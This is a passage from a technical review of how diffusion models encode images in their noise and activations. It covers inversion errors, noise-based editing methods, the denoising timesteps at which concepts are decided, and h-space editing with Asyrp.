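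The Jacobian of this map is Σ^(1/2) at every x_T, so a direction has the same effect on every image. This remains true when sampling takes many steps. *Causality–Δ* (2026) derives the best possible denoiser for Gaussian data in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. At each noise level, the denoiser multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. All of these matrices have the same eigenvectors, so applying them in sequence never turns one component into another. The resulting directions are consistent across images, but they describe patterns of pixels. No fixed pattern of light and dark would add a smile or a pair of glasses to every face, and data that contain such features are not Gaussian.

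### Two clusters: directions with uneven effects

Many concepts, such as whether a person wears glasses, divide images into groups with few cases in between. A simple dataset of this kind consists of single numbers in two equal-sized clusters, one centered at −1 and the other at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In one dimension, the paths of a deterministic sampler cannot cross, so they keep the noise values in order. If 69% of noise values lie below a given x_T, then 69% of the data lie below its output. This rule fixes the whole map:

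| x_T | Share of noise below x_T | Output x_0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46.0% | −0.86 |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 1.11 |

Moving x_T from 0.5 to 1.5, a full standard deviation of the noise, shifts the output by only 0.14. Moving it from 0.1 to −0.1 flips the output from one cluster to the other. Per unit of noise, the second move changes the output about 60 times as much. Adding the same vector to many codes would barely change most of the outputs but would abruptly switch a few to the other cluster.

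In this example, the direction matches the concept because positive noise always gives the positive cluster. The noise in a real model has thousands of dimensions, and the boundary between the two groups can curve through them. A step that crosses the boundary from one x_T may therefore run alongside it from another. The same step may instead cross the boundaries for other concepts, which lie in the same space.

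Any map from a Gaussian to clustered data has this steep boundary, whether it takes one step or a thousand. A Gaussian has no gaps, so a continuous map that reaches both clusters must also produce the values between them. Those values rarely occur in the data, so only a tiny share of the noise can lead to them, and the output must change very quickly there. The same constraint applies to a GAN that generates images directly from Z, and it is related to Karras and colleagues' hair-length example.

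StyleGAN's mapping network can avoid this problem by placing the two groups far apart in W and letting the image change gradually across the gap. An ordinary diffusion model has no such learned space between its starting noise and the image, although some training methods try to make the noise space smoother. This difference comes from the fixed distribution of the noise and would remain even if the sampler took only one step.

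### What the noise does encode

Inverting the formula for Gaussian data gives the encoder, which takes images back to noise. This encoder is the optimal transport map, which means it moves the data less than any other way of turning the data distribution into Gaussian noise, as measured by the average squared distance between each starting point and its destination. For images, the squared distance is the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Khrulkov and colleagues conjectured that the diffusion encoder comes very close to the optimal transport map for other kinds of data as well.

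They tested the idea on random, irregular distributions, 100 in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions. For each distribution, they drew a set of points, computed each point's noise code, and added up the squared distances between each point and its code. They then had a program find the pairing of the same points and codes with the smallest total squared distance. The two totals never differed by more than 6 parts in 10¹⁵, which is about the computer's rounding error.

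A matching test on images is less informative. Khrulkov and colleagues inverted 500 photographs each of cats, dogs and wild animals, and the encoder's pairing of photographs and codes was again the closest overall. With so few images in a space of 196,608 dimensions, this only requires each code to resemble its own photograph slightly more than it resembles the others. They call the exact match unsurprising.

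Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022), in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*, showed that the conjecture cannot hold in general. They used a standard test, which says that a smooth map is optimal exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues at any point. If the conjecture held for a distribution and for all its noised versions, two matrices derived from that distribution would have to commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order would give the same result. Lavenant and Santambrogio built a slightly distorted two-dimensional Gaussian for which they do not. At the origin, the question comes down to these two matrices:

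[0 1; 1 0] and [24 0; 0 0]

Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a different result, so the conjecture must fail either for this distribution or for one of its noised versions. It does hold for Gaussian data and for data with the same shape in every direction. Tanana (2017) had already found that a closely related map generally differs from the optimal one, in *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation*. Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025) study the question for rectified flows, a variant of flow matching that straightens the paths from noise to data, in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport*. They work out the Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture cases explicitly.

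Khrulkov and colleagues reply that the counterexample establishes a difference only at a single point, and that their numerical test found no measurable difference for it. The first objection is weak, because continuous maps that differ at one point also differ in a small region around it. The numerical result is stronger evidence, and Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the map looks almost optimal. But a test on a finite sample can miss small deviations, because the encoder's pairing remains optimal until swapping some of the codes would lower the total squared distance.

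Near-optimal transport would explain what x_T encodes about the image. If the sampler changes each noise array's pixel values as little as possible, the noise and the finished image should share their broad arrangement of light, dark and colour, and two models given the same noise should make images with similar arrangements. Khrulkov and colleagues trained separate models on cats, dogs and wild animals and gave all three the same x_T. In most cases, the three animals had a similar pose and texture. A model that generates a chosen category of object produced roosters, pizzas, crabs and corgis with matching textures from the same x_T. BigGAN images generated from a shared code showed no such match.

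Two face models, one trained on photographs and the other on artworks, also generated faces with matching gender, hairstyles and even moustaches when they started from the same noise. This suggests that x_T can influence features that people have names for. But the researchers made the artwork model by training the photograph model a little further, so the resemblance may come partly from shared weights. All of these comparisons rely on looking at samples, and none identifies a direction for a single feature.

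Distance in pixels is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning changes. Shifting a face slightly to the left changes more pixels than adding thin glasses, but only the glasses change an attribute of the person. Khrulkov and colleagues concede that pixel-based distance "seems suboptimal" for images and suggest designing a diffusion process around learned features instead. Other researchers keep the diffusion process unchanged and choose directions in the noise by their effect on the denoiser's activations.

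### Errors in inverted noise

To look for directions using real photographs, a researcher first needs the noise behind each one. DDIM inversion supplies it only approximately. Solving the DDIM update for x_t gives

x_t = √(α_t / α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + [√(1 − α_t) − √(α_t(1 − α_{t−1}) / α_{t−1})] · ε_t

The formula for x_t requires ε_t, the denoiser's output for x_t, which is not yet known. Inversion uses the output for x_{t−1} instead. The resulting error is small when neighbouring states are close together, but it is spread unevenly across the image.

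Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, generated images from known noise, inverted them, and compared the result with the original noise. As a measure of leftover structure, they took the 20 strongest correlations between values within patches of 8 by 8 locations and averaged them. Some of their results were:

| Model | Random noise | Inverted noise | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
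| Pixel model for 32 by 32 images | 0.039 | 0.382 | 0.964 |
| DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels | 0.039 | 0.498 | 0.936 |
| Latent diffusion model for faces | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion transformer | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.748 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.637 |

The inverted noise sometimes shows the rough outline of the pictured object. Errors are worst in smooth areas, such as sky or a plain wall, where the inverted values cluster too closely around zero. In DeepFloyd IF, their standard deviation was 0.46 in smooth areas and 0.72 elsewhere, compared with 1 for real noise. Staniszewski and colleagues traced most of the error in smooth areas to the first 10% of the inversion steps, when the image is still almost clean. They found similar patterns in flow-matching models.

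These errors make the codes harder to edit. When the researchers interpolated between pairs of original noise arrays, image quality stayed steady along the whole path, but between inverted arrays, quality and variety fell towards the middle. They also changed the prompt while keeping the noise fixed, and scored how well the change in the image matched the change in the text. In DeepFloyd IF, the score was 0.776 with the original noise and 0.676 with the inverted noise. The gap was smaller in the diffusion transformer, which scored 0.570 with the original noise and 0.541 with the inverted noise.

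A code can therefore reproduce an image well and still be a poor starting point for changing it. Bodin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test. They inverted 200 photographs with varying numbers of steps and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether each code could plausibly be a Gaussian draw. Most codes that passed reproduced their photographs well, but so did many that failed. Discarding the failed codes before interpolating removed many of the low-quality blends.

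To reduce the correlation, Staniszewski and colleagues propose replacing the first few inversion steps with ordinary random noise added to the image, then inverting from there. Replacing 2 of 50 steps in DeepFloyd IF cut the correlation from 0.64 to 0.05, the level of real noise, and left the average reconstruction error at 0.07. (The 0.64 differs from the value in the table because this test used fewer steps.) In the diffusion transformer, the same change removed the correlation but raised the error from 0.05 to 0.07, and replacing 10 steps raised it to 0.15.

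Staniszewski and colleagues also tried earlier inversion methods on Stable Diffusion XL. Pix2Pix-Zero and ReNoise, which adjust the predicted noise to look more Gaussian, lowered the correlation only from 0.16 to between 0.13 and 0.15. A different numerical solver lowered it to 0.09 but doubled the reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.06. Their own remedy also reached 0.09, with an error of 0.04, but because it adds random noise, one photograph has many possible codes.

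Directions fitted to inverted photographs can be misleading because inversion leaves structure in the noise. A classifier could separate codes of beach scenes from codes of crowds by detecting leftover smooth patches. The resulting boundary would describe inversion errors, and adding its perpendicular vector to fresh noise might not produce a beach.

### Stochastic sampling: one noise array per step

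With a stochastic sampler such as DDPM, the code is the much longer one that Wu and De la Torre defined. It consists of x_T plus one noise array r_t per step, or about 197 million numbers for 1000 steps. They call their reformulation "purely definitional", so it does not make the code any more meaningful. It is useful because of what a user can do with a code that contains all the randomness.

#### CycleDiffusion

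Diffusion users had noticed that two models given the same random seed often make similar images. Wu and De la Torre turned this into an editing method called CycleDiffusion, which finds the noise behind an image under one model or prompt and reuses it under another. To edit a photograph by changing the prompt, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to a chosen timestep, and start both the original and the edited version from the resulting state.
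2. Draw a slightly cleaner state x_{t−1} from the distribution that the noising process allows, given x_t and the photograph.
3. Compute r_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t)) / σ_t, where μ_t(x_t) is the sampler's update under the original prompt, before it adds any random noise.
4. Update the edited version under the new prompt, using the same r_t.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches 0.

In 150 edits with Stable Diffusion, CycleDiffusion preserved the source image better than two other methods. Its structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.731. SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then denoises it under a new prompt, scored 0.512, and DDIB, which uses DDIM inversion, scored 0.653. SDEdit's images matched the new prompt slightly better, scoring 0.344 against CycleDiffusion's 0.334.

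Wu and De la Torre also tried to explain why the same code gives similar images. Let B_t be an upper limit on the distance between the two versions at timestep t. They derive

B_{t−1} ≤ (K_t + 1) · B_t + S_t

where K_t limits how strongly the update responds to a change in its input, and S_t limits how much it responds to the change of prompt. The two versions start out identical, so B_T is 0. But the limit compounds over the steps. Even if K_t were only 0.01 at each of 1000 steps and S_t were constant, the final limit would be about two million times S_t. The formula permits the images to stay close but comes nowhere near guaranteeing it, and Wu and De la Torre say that the question needs further study.

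A diffusion model's Gaussian code can also offer precise control over a face without named directions. Wu and De la Torre used a face-recognition network to guide a search of several models' latent spaces for codes whose images matched the face in a reference photograph. Across four reference faces, a latent diffusion model with deterministic sampling reached similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.91, while StyleGAN2 reached 0.50 to 0.60. However, users have to repeat the search for each new target, and it doesn't produce a reusable slider for age.

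#### Edit-friendly noise maps

The natural noise of a stochastic sampler is hard to edit. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023) recorded every noise array while generating images, so the recorded noise contained no inversion error. When they changed the prompt but reused the arrays, the structure of the image changed too. Flipping all the arrays, or shifting them a few pixels to the right, produced a completely different image rather than a flipped or shifted copy.

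Codes from CycleDiffusion's encoder behaved the same way in their tests. This seems to conflict with CycleDiffusion's high similarity scores, but the settings differed. Wu and De la Torre scored a version that adds only a tenth as much random noise as DDPM. It can also start from a partly noised photograph, which retains much of the original layout. For each photograph, they kept the best result from many trials, and they did the same for the comparison methods.

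Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues replace the natural code with one that carries more of the image. They first make a noisy copy of the photograph for every timestep, using the usual noising formula but independent noise n_t each time. In the ordinary noising process, neighbouring states share most of their noise, but here they share none, so x_t and x_{t−1} are much further apart. The method then computes r_t from each pair of states, from T down, with the same formula as CycleDiffusion, so this code also reproduces the photograph almost exactly.

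The larger jumps between states need larger noise arrays. If the denoiser's estimates were perfect, the variance of r_t would be 2(1 − α_{t−1})/σ_t² − 1, instead of the usual 1. With α_{t−1} at 0.5 and σ_t² at 0.02, the standard deviation would be 7. Neighbouring arrays also tend to be negatively correlated, because each n_t enters one of them with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues measured both effects in a model trained on varied photographs.

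These codes are far from Gaussian, but they are easier to edit. Shifting all the arrays by up to 16 pixels shifts the picture with only minor damage. To recolour a region, a user takes the difference between the desired colours and the predicted clean image, then adds a multiple of it to the arrays at a range of timesteps. A new prompt changes the content but mostly keeps the layout. Because the n_t are random, each inversion gives a different version of the edit.

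However, the space can no longer be used to generate new images, because an edit-friendly code exists only for an image the user already has. A GAN user can generate an image from a random z. The edits that work directly on the noise are also limited to pixel changes, such as shifts and colour adjustments, so changes of meaning still come from the prompt. *LEDITS* (2023) likewise uses edit-friendly noise to preserve the photograph and relies on a separate method, semantic guidance, to change its meaning by adjusting the denoiser's noise estimate at each step.

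## When during denoising is each concept decided?

A vector added to an intermediate state x_t can change only what the remaining denoising steps have yet to determine. The same vector might turn a dog into a cat if added early, but only roughen the dog's fur if added after its shape is set. So a researcher who wants to attribute a concept to a direction also needs to know at which steps the direction has that effect.

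With a stochastic sampler, researchers can test when a concept is decided by pausing generation at x_t and restarting it many times with fresh noise. If nearly every finished image shows a dog, the subject was already decided by timestep t. This test doesn't work with DDIM, which is deterministic and would produce the same image every time. Li and Chen (2024) point out in *Critical windows* that another experiment works with both kinds of sampler. Researchers can add noise to a finished image up to timestep t, denoise it again, and see which features survive.

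### Coarse features first

Ho and colleagues tried this on faces in 2020 and reported that a little noise preserved everything except fine details, while a lot preserved only large-scale features. Choi, Lee and colleagues examined the pattern more closely in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022), using the signal-to-noise ratio α_t / (1 − α_t) to measure how much of the image remains.

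Their first experiment did not use a diffusion model. They took 200 random pairs of celebrity photographs and made two noisy copies of one photograph in each pair and one noisy copy of the other. They then measured the perceptual distance between copies of the same photograph and between copies of different photographs. At low noise, copies of the same photograph looked alike and copies of different photographs did not. As the noise grew, the two distances approached the same value, so the copies no longer showed which photograph they came from. Most of this change happened between signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.01.

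Next, they added different amounts of noise to photographs and had a trained model regenerate an image from each noisy version. The results suggested that denoising has three stages. The timesteps below are approximate and apply to Ho and colleagues' 1000-step schedule.

| Stage | Signal-to-noise ratio | Timesteps | What the new image shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Below 0.01 | 1000 to 675 | Overall colours |
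| Content | 0.01 to 1 | 675 to 260 | Recognisable content |
| Clean-up | Above 1 | 260 to 0 | Almost everything |

Choi and colleagues set these boundaries by looking at sample images, so they are rough. A training experiment indirectly supports them. When the researchers put less weight on the clean-up stage during training, the FID for a face model fell from 7.86 to 6.92, and models of birds, dogs, flowers and artworks improved too.

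Image statistics explain much of the order. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that broad patterns in images are much stronger than fine ones, so they survive more noise. A pattern with variance λ is as strong as the noise when α_t·λ = 1 − α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + λ). A pattern with λ = 100 reaches this point at α_t ≈ 0.01, near the start of generation, while one with λ = 0.01 reaches it at α_t ≈ 0.99, near the end. Park and colleagues found a similar shift from broad to fine patterns in the directions that most affect the denoiser's activations.

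### How one stable point becomes two

Variance explains why broad patterns appear early, but not how a generator commits to one of two alternatives, such as a dog or a cat. The simplest model of such a choice has two equal clusters of data, centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ. The sampler follows the score, the direction in which noisy data become more likely. The denoiser supplies it, since the score equals −ε_t / √(1 − α_t) for an ideal denoiser. In this report's notation, the formula that Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derive for the two clusters is

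score = −x / v_t + (√α_t · μ / v_t) · tanh(√α_t · μ·x / v_t)

where v_t = α_t·σ² + 1 − α_t is the variance of each cluster after noising. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. Here it equals the probability that x came from the cluster at μ minus the probability that it came from the other. When the noise is strong, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and little remains except the pull towards zero. As the noise falls, the second term pulls x towards the likelier cluster.

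Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, work out when the balance tips for data that take only the values −1 and 1. They look for points where the stochastic sampler's average movement is zero, which requires

(1 + α_t) · x = 2√α_t · tanh(√α_t · x / (1 − α_t))

The left side is a straight line in x and the right side is an S-shaped curve. At high noise they meet only at x = 0, which is stable, so the sampler tends to return nearby states to it. As the noise falls, the curve gets steeper at the origin, until its slope there, 2α_t/(1 − α_t), matches the line's slope, 1 + α_t. That happens at α_t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. From then on, zero is unstable and there are two new stable points, one on each side of it. At α_t = 0.6 they are at about −0.91 and 0.91.

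Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. Both values are equally likely in the data, but each sample has to end at one of them. Raya and Ambrogioni argue that which value a sample reaches depends almost entirely on the random noise added around the critical moment. Noise added earlier fades as the state returns to zero, and noise added later fades as the state returns to the nearer stable point.

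This suggests that a stochastic sampler could skip the earliest steps. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on five image datasets by starting from pure noise at later and later timesteps. Quality stayed roughly level up to a certain point, then dropped sharply. With only ten DDPM steps on small photographs, a well-chosen late start improved the FID from 43.35 to 28.77. The result also fits Song and colleagues' finding that the same x_T leads to very different images under DDPM.

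The formula also shows how the effect of a fixed vector depends on the timestep. Take the earlier example of two clusters at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose a state lies at the centre of the lower cluster after noising, and an editor adds 0.5 to it. The chance that a stochastic sampler will finish in the upper cluster changes as follows:

| α_t | Before the edit | After the edit |
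|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.01% | 0.04% |

Only the middle edit has much effect. Noise added later mostly erases the early edit, and the late edit leaves the state far from the boundary. DDIM adds no noise, so in this example the sign of x alone determines the final cluster. The edit at α_t = 0.01 moves x from −0.1 to 0.4 and always switches the outcome. The other two edits leave x negative, so they never switch it. The best time for an edit therefore depends on the sampler as well as the concept.

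### Speciation time

Biroli and colleagues extend the two-cluster analysis to real images. They use "speciation" for the point at which generation commits to one of the main classes in the data, and they predict its timing from a single number.

They measure time by a quantity s, defined by α = e^(−2s), which runs from 0 for a clean image to about 5 for pure noise. If the clean data have covariance matrix C_0, the noised data have covariance

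C(s) = e^(−2s) · C_0 + (1 − e^(−2s)) · I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the main difference between two classes lies along the first principal component, which has variance Λ. After noising, the data contribute Λ·e^(−2s) to the variance in that direction, and the noise contributes 1 − e^(−2s). The noise hides the class when the two contributions are about equal. If Λ is large, this happens when e^(−2s) is small, so the noise contributes nearly 1. Setting Λ·e^(−2s) = 1 gives the speciation time:

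s_S = ½ · ln Λ

For one pair of LSUN image categories at 64 by 64 pixels, Λ was 60.52. The speciation time is therefore ½ · ln 60.52 = 2.05, which corresponds to α = 0.017. At that point the image is multiplied by 0.13 and the noise by 0.99, so a person would see almost nothing but noise. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this is around timestep 635 of 1000.

To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues paused generation at different times, made two copies of each state, and continued the copies with independent noise. They then used a classifier to check whether both copies ended in the same class. Agreement rose from chance (50%) well before the predicted time to almost 100% well after it. They ran this test on five datasets covering four pairs of classes, with one pair (pandas and seashores) tested at two image sizes. When they divided time by each dataset's predicted s_S, the five agreement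 curves looked much alike.

Resolution also affects the timing. Going from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 pixels raised Λ for the pandas and seashores from 3.05 to 12.11, and the speciation time from 0.56 to 1.25. Larger images have more pixels that carry the difference between the two classes, so the difference remains detectable at higher noise levels.

The formula gives a time scale rather than an exact moment, since Biroli and colleagues call the choice of 1 in Λ·e^(−2s) = 1 a convention. They also picked classes that differ strongly. Thin glasses account for far less variance than the difference between a panda and a beach, so by the same reasoning their presence should be decided much later.

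### Critical windows

Concepts are often nested, in the way that a brown cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. Li and Chen study how such features are decided one after another. They use the term critical window for a narrow interval of generation in which a feature of the final image emerges.

If we add noise to pictures of brown cats and then denoise them, the colour can change once there is enough noise to make brown cats indistinguishable from other cats. With still more noise, cats begin to overlap with other subjects, and the species can change too. Li and Chen prove that between these two noise levels, the output closely matches the full range of cats. Generation runs from noise to image, so it fixes the species before the colour.

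Their proof assumes an ideal denoiser and data made up of compact clusters. In the same time units as s, the lower limit depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between the centres of the brown-cat clusters and those of cats in general. The upper limit depends mainly on the logarithm of the smallest distance from a cat cluster to anything else. If these distances were 5 and 50, the gap between the limits would be about ln(50/5) = 2.3 units, ignoring smaller terms. If they were 5 and 6, it would be only 0.18, and the smaller terms could close it. Concepts that differ by similar amounts may therefore have no clear order.

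*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed the assumption about clusters and extended the result to language models, which write text one token at a time. For these models, cutting off the end of a text corresponds to adding noise. If enough of a story about a cat is missing, the model may continue it as a story about a dog. Critical windows can therefore arise without Gaussian noise, whenever a model builds its output through a series of random choices. A GAN instead generates its output in a single pass.

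### Experiments with partly noised images

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the noising-and-denoising experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They used a model that generates 256 by 256 images without being told the category. For each noise level, they passed 10,000 photographs, ten per category, and the regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared the two sets of activations at every layer.

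The classifier's final layer, which identifies the category, gave similar results until about the halfway timestep, where the similarity dropped sharply. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, changed gradually and was the highest of any layer beyond the halfway point.

Some small features therefore survived after the subject changed. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and with more noise it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a sofa's armrests took on the shape of a car's headlights. These results conflict with Ho and colleagues' conclusion that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

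Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a category determines a few large parts, and each part determines smaller ones over many levels, which lets them calculate the best possible denoising exactly. When there are many levels, the chance of recovering the category drops suddenly at a certain amount of noise, while the chance of recovering small features declines smoothly as noise increases. They report that a mixture of Gaussian clusters cannot reproduce this pattern. The two-cluster theory may therefore work well for the choice of subject but less well for texture, which is decided gradually.

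*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also looks at how changes spread. It uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space, to compare 344 images and 128 regenerated versions of each. Changes in distant parts of the picture were most strongly linked at 60% to 70% of the full noising time, which the paper identifies with the change of category. The difference from the halfway point is hard to interpret because the same fraction of timesteps can correspond to different amounts of noise on different schedules.

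*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting noise levels directly. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each image 12 times from each level, for 46,080 restarts in all. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from ten categories of animals and vehicles. Khilar counted a choice as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome at that level and at every lower one.

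The choice between a vehicle and an animal settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact category at 1.1. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise added to an unscaled image, so the signal-to-noise ratios are 0.17 and 0.83. Both are in the range that Choi and colleagues called the content stage.

Khilar also found that the splits were usually lopsided. In the symmetric theory, one peak in the distribution divides into two, but in real data the peak more often drifts towards one category, and a separate peak for the other appears later. The typical imbalance was mild, equivalent to a 54-to-46 division between the categories.

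The measurement method can exaggerate how far apart the decisions are. When Khilar measured the noise level at which a classifier's scores formed two groups, vehicles separated from animals at 5.8 times the level at which animals separated from each other. Restarting the generation gave a ratio of only about 2. Both tests gave much the same order, and the averages and covariances of the pixels predicted most of that order.

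### Large text-to-image models

A text-to-image model uses the prompt at every denoising step, so researchers can also test when a concept is decided by changing the prompt partway through generation. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. For example, the prompt might change from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the finished image showed an old person.

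The researchers repeated the switch at different timesteps for about 800 descriptions and five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. For each concept, they estimated the latest timestep at which the switch still worked half the time. On their scale, larger values mean earlier in generation.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender could enter around the middle, and accessories could usually enter later. The halfway mark for accessories was 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Other physical traits had to enter earlier than accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a halfway mark of 0.69.

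Concepts settle in broadly the same order in these models, but the exact timing differs. They settled earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use rectified flow, than in the other three. Differences between noise schedules may partly explain this.

How late the prompt could introduce a concept also depended on the scene. In Stable Diffusion XL, it could introduce a baby later at a playground than at a bus stop, while the opposite was true for a teenager. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be introduced especially early. A timestep that works for a concept in one picture may therefore be too late in another.

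Sammani and colleagues found that switching the prompt during denoising can compete with an established editing method if the timestep is chosen well. The established method inverts the image and controls the model's attention maps. Switching prompts at the 50% mark preserved the original image better (a similarity of 0.889 against 0.867) and changed it more in the intended direction (0.139 against 0.098). Switching earlier, at the 90% mark, raised the score for intended change to 0.196 but reduced the similarity to 0.768, because more of the image could still change.

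*Not All Steps Matter* (2026) tracks activity in the parts of cross-attention that carry information from the prompt into the image. Activity faded fastest for content such as nudity, then for objects such as churches, and last for styles such as Picasso's. This result and the finding about style can both be true, because that experiment measured the last step at which a concept can be added, while this one measured how long the model keeps working on it. A style may need to enter early because it affects the whole composition, yet still require work in later steps to produce the brushstrokes.

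Prompt switching is also a limited measure of when a concept is decided, because it shows how long new text can override the image so far, which may depend on how strongly the sampler follows the prompt. Researchers can also look for these changes inside the network. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt switches to test whether learned features of the activations reveal when a change was introduced.

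### A direction and a time window

A user can make a face look older with a GAN by choosing a direction and a strength. With a diffusion model, the user must also choose a time window during denoising. An edit applied too early may change the person's identity or the background, or later noise may erase it. If the edit is applied too late, the face's apparent age is already set. The window varies with the concept, the model, the sampler and the rest of the image, so a published direction is incomplete without its time window.

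StyleGAN users have a similar choice of which layers to edit, but InterFaceGAN's pose vector also worked when applied to all layers at once, so choosing layers only refined the edit. A diffusion user could add one vector throughout denoising to cover the timesteps when its concept can still change, but this works only if the vector has the same meaning at every timestep.

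## Can the denoiser's internal activations serve as a GAN-like latent space?

Kwon and colleagues wanted to edit diffusion images the way GAN users edit theirs, by finding one vector and adding it to the code of any image. They chose to add it in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. Their method, Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), shifts these activations while the sampler runs, without changing the trained weights.

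### Why not edit the starting noise?

Kwon and colleagues rejected the simplest approach, adjusting x_T until the finished image matches a description such as "smiling face", because earlier attempts had produced distorted images or the wrong changes. They cite *DiffusionCLIP* (2021), which retrains the whole diffusion model for each kind of edit. One comparison in that paper kept the weights fixed and used the same training objective to adjust the noised image instead. This could not move images into styles the model had never learned, which the paper attributes to the limits of the learned distribution.

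An unchanged network turns any plausible noise array into the kind of image it learned to make. Shifting the activations changes the computation, so this limit no longer applies. That may be why Asyrp could turn photographs into Pixar-style characters with a model trained only on celebrity photographs.

The starting noise works better than this suggests for changes that the model has learned. Haas and colleagues averaged the difference between the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces and added the result to the codes of new faces. A few labelled examples were enough to find a stable smile direction in h-space. Using the starting noise, x_T, as the code gave a similar result, but took more than 200 examples.

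### How Asyrp makes an edit

Another option is to add a shift δ to the predicted noise, ε_t. DDIM uses ε_t twice in each step, once in the predicted clean image P_t and once in D_t, the direction pointing to x_t. The shift pushes the two terms in opposite directions, so they largely cancel. Asyrp therefore applies it only to the first term:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(shifted ε_t) + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_t

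Kwon and colleagues first tried optimising δ directly. The edit was weak on the image they had fitted it to and distorted other images. They got better results by adding a shift Δh_t to the bottleneck activations h_t, from which the rest of the U-Net computes a shifted ε_t. This method runs the denoiser twice per step, once with Δh_t and once without.

A text description sets the goal. To learn a shift for "smiling", a program generates an image twice from the same x_T, with and without the edit, and compares the two predicted clean images at each step. CLIP converts both images into vectors, and ΔI is the difference between them. Similarly, ΔT is the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face". The training loss is

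L = λ₁ · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂ · |P_edit − P_source|

The first term is small when the image changes in the way the text describes. The second penalises every difference between the two images, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Optimising a separate Δh_t for every timestep was slow and needed careful tuning, so Kwon and colleagues trained a small network that takes h_t and t and outputs the shift Δh_t. The network has two layers and processes each of the bottleneck's 64 locations separately. Training on 1,000 images with 40 denoising steps took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. Each attribute needs its own network, and the shift depends on the image and the timestep, so the basic method does not produce a single reusable vector.

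Asyrp edits only the early part of generation, from T down to a timestep t_edit. Kwon and colleagues choose t_edit by measuring the perceptual distance between the finished image and the predicted clean image. Editing stops when this distance falls to about 0.33 on average, or lower if CLIP's vectors for the two descriptions are far apart. In the face model, t_edit was 513 for a smile, 446 for the Pixar style and 321 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo. Ordinary DDIM then continues to timestep 167, after which the sampler adds fresh noise to sharpen the details. The smile edit thus covers the coarse stage that Choi and colleagues described and the first part of the content stage.

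### Do the two terms really cancel?

Kwon and colleagues present the cancellation as a theorem. If δ shifts ε_t in both terms, the next state changes by

[√(1 − α_{t−1}) − √(1 − α_t) · √(α_{t−1} / α_t)] · δ

They call this change negligible because they assume that β_t = 1 − α_t/α_{t−1} never exceeds a small value such as 0.001. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, β_t reaches 0.02, but the change is still only 0.3% to 1% of δ at each of the 1000 steps. The change is much larger when the sampler takes fewer, bigger steps. With 40 steps, the first step changes the state by about 28% of δ.

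Even a tiny change per step can matter if it recurs a thousand times. The total is easier to see in a form of DDIM that Song and colleagues derived by dividing the update by √α_{t−1}. Let y_t = x_t / √α_t and s_t = √((1 − α_t) / α_t). Then

y_{t−1} = y_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) · ε_t

Adding the same δ to ε_t at every step contributes −(s_t − s_{t−1}) · δ each time. In the sum over all steps, the intermediate values of s cancel, leaving

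total change = −(s_T − s_0) · δ = −s_T · δ

since s_0 is 0. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, s_T is about 157. If the denoiser's later estimates stayed the same, the finished image would therefore move by 157 times δ, whatever the number of steps.

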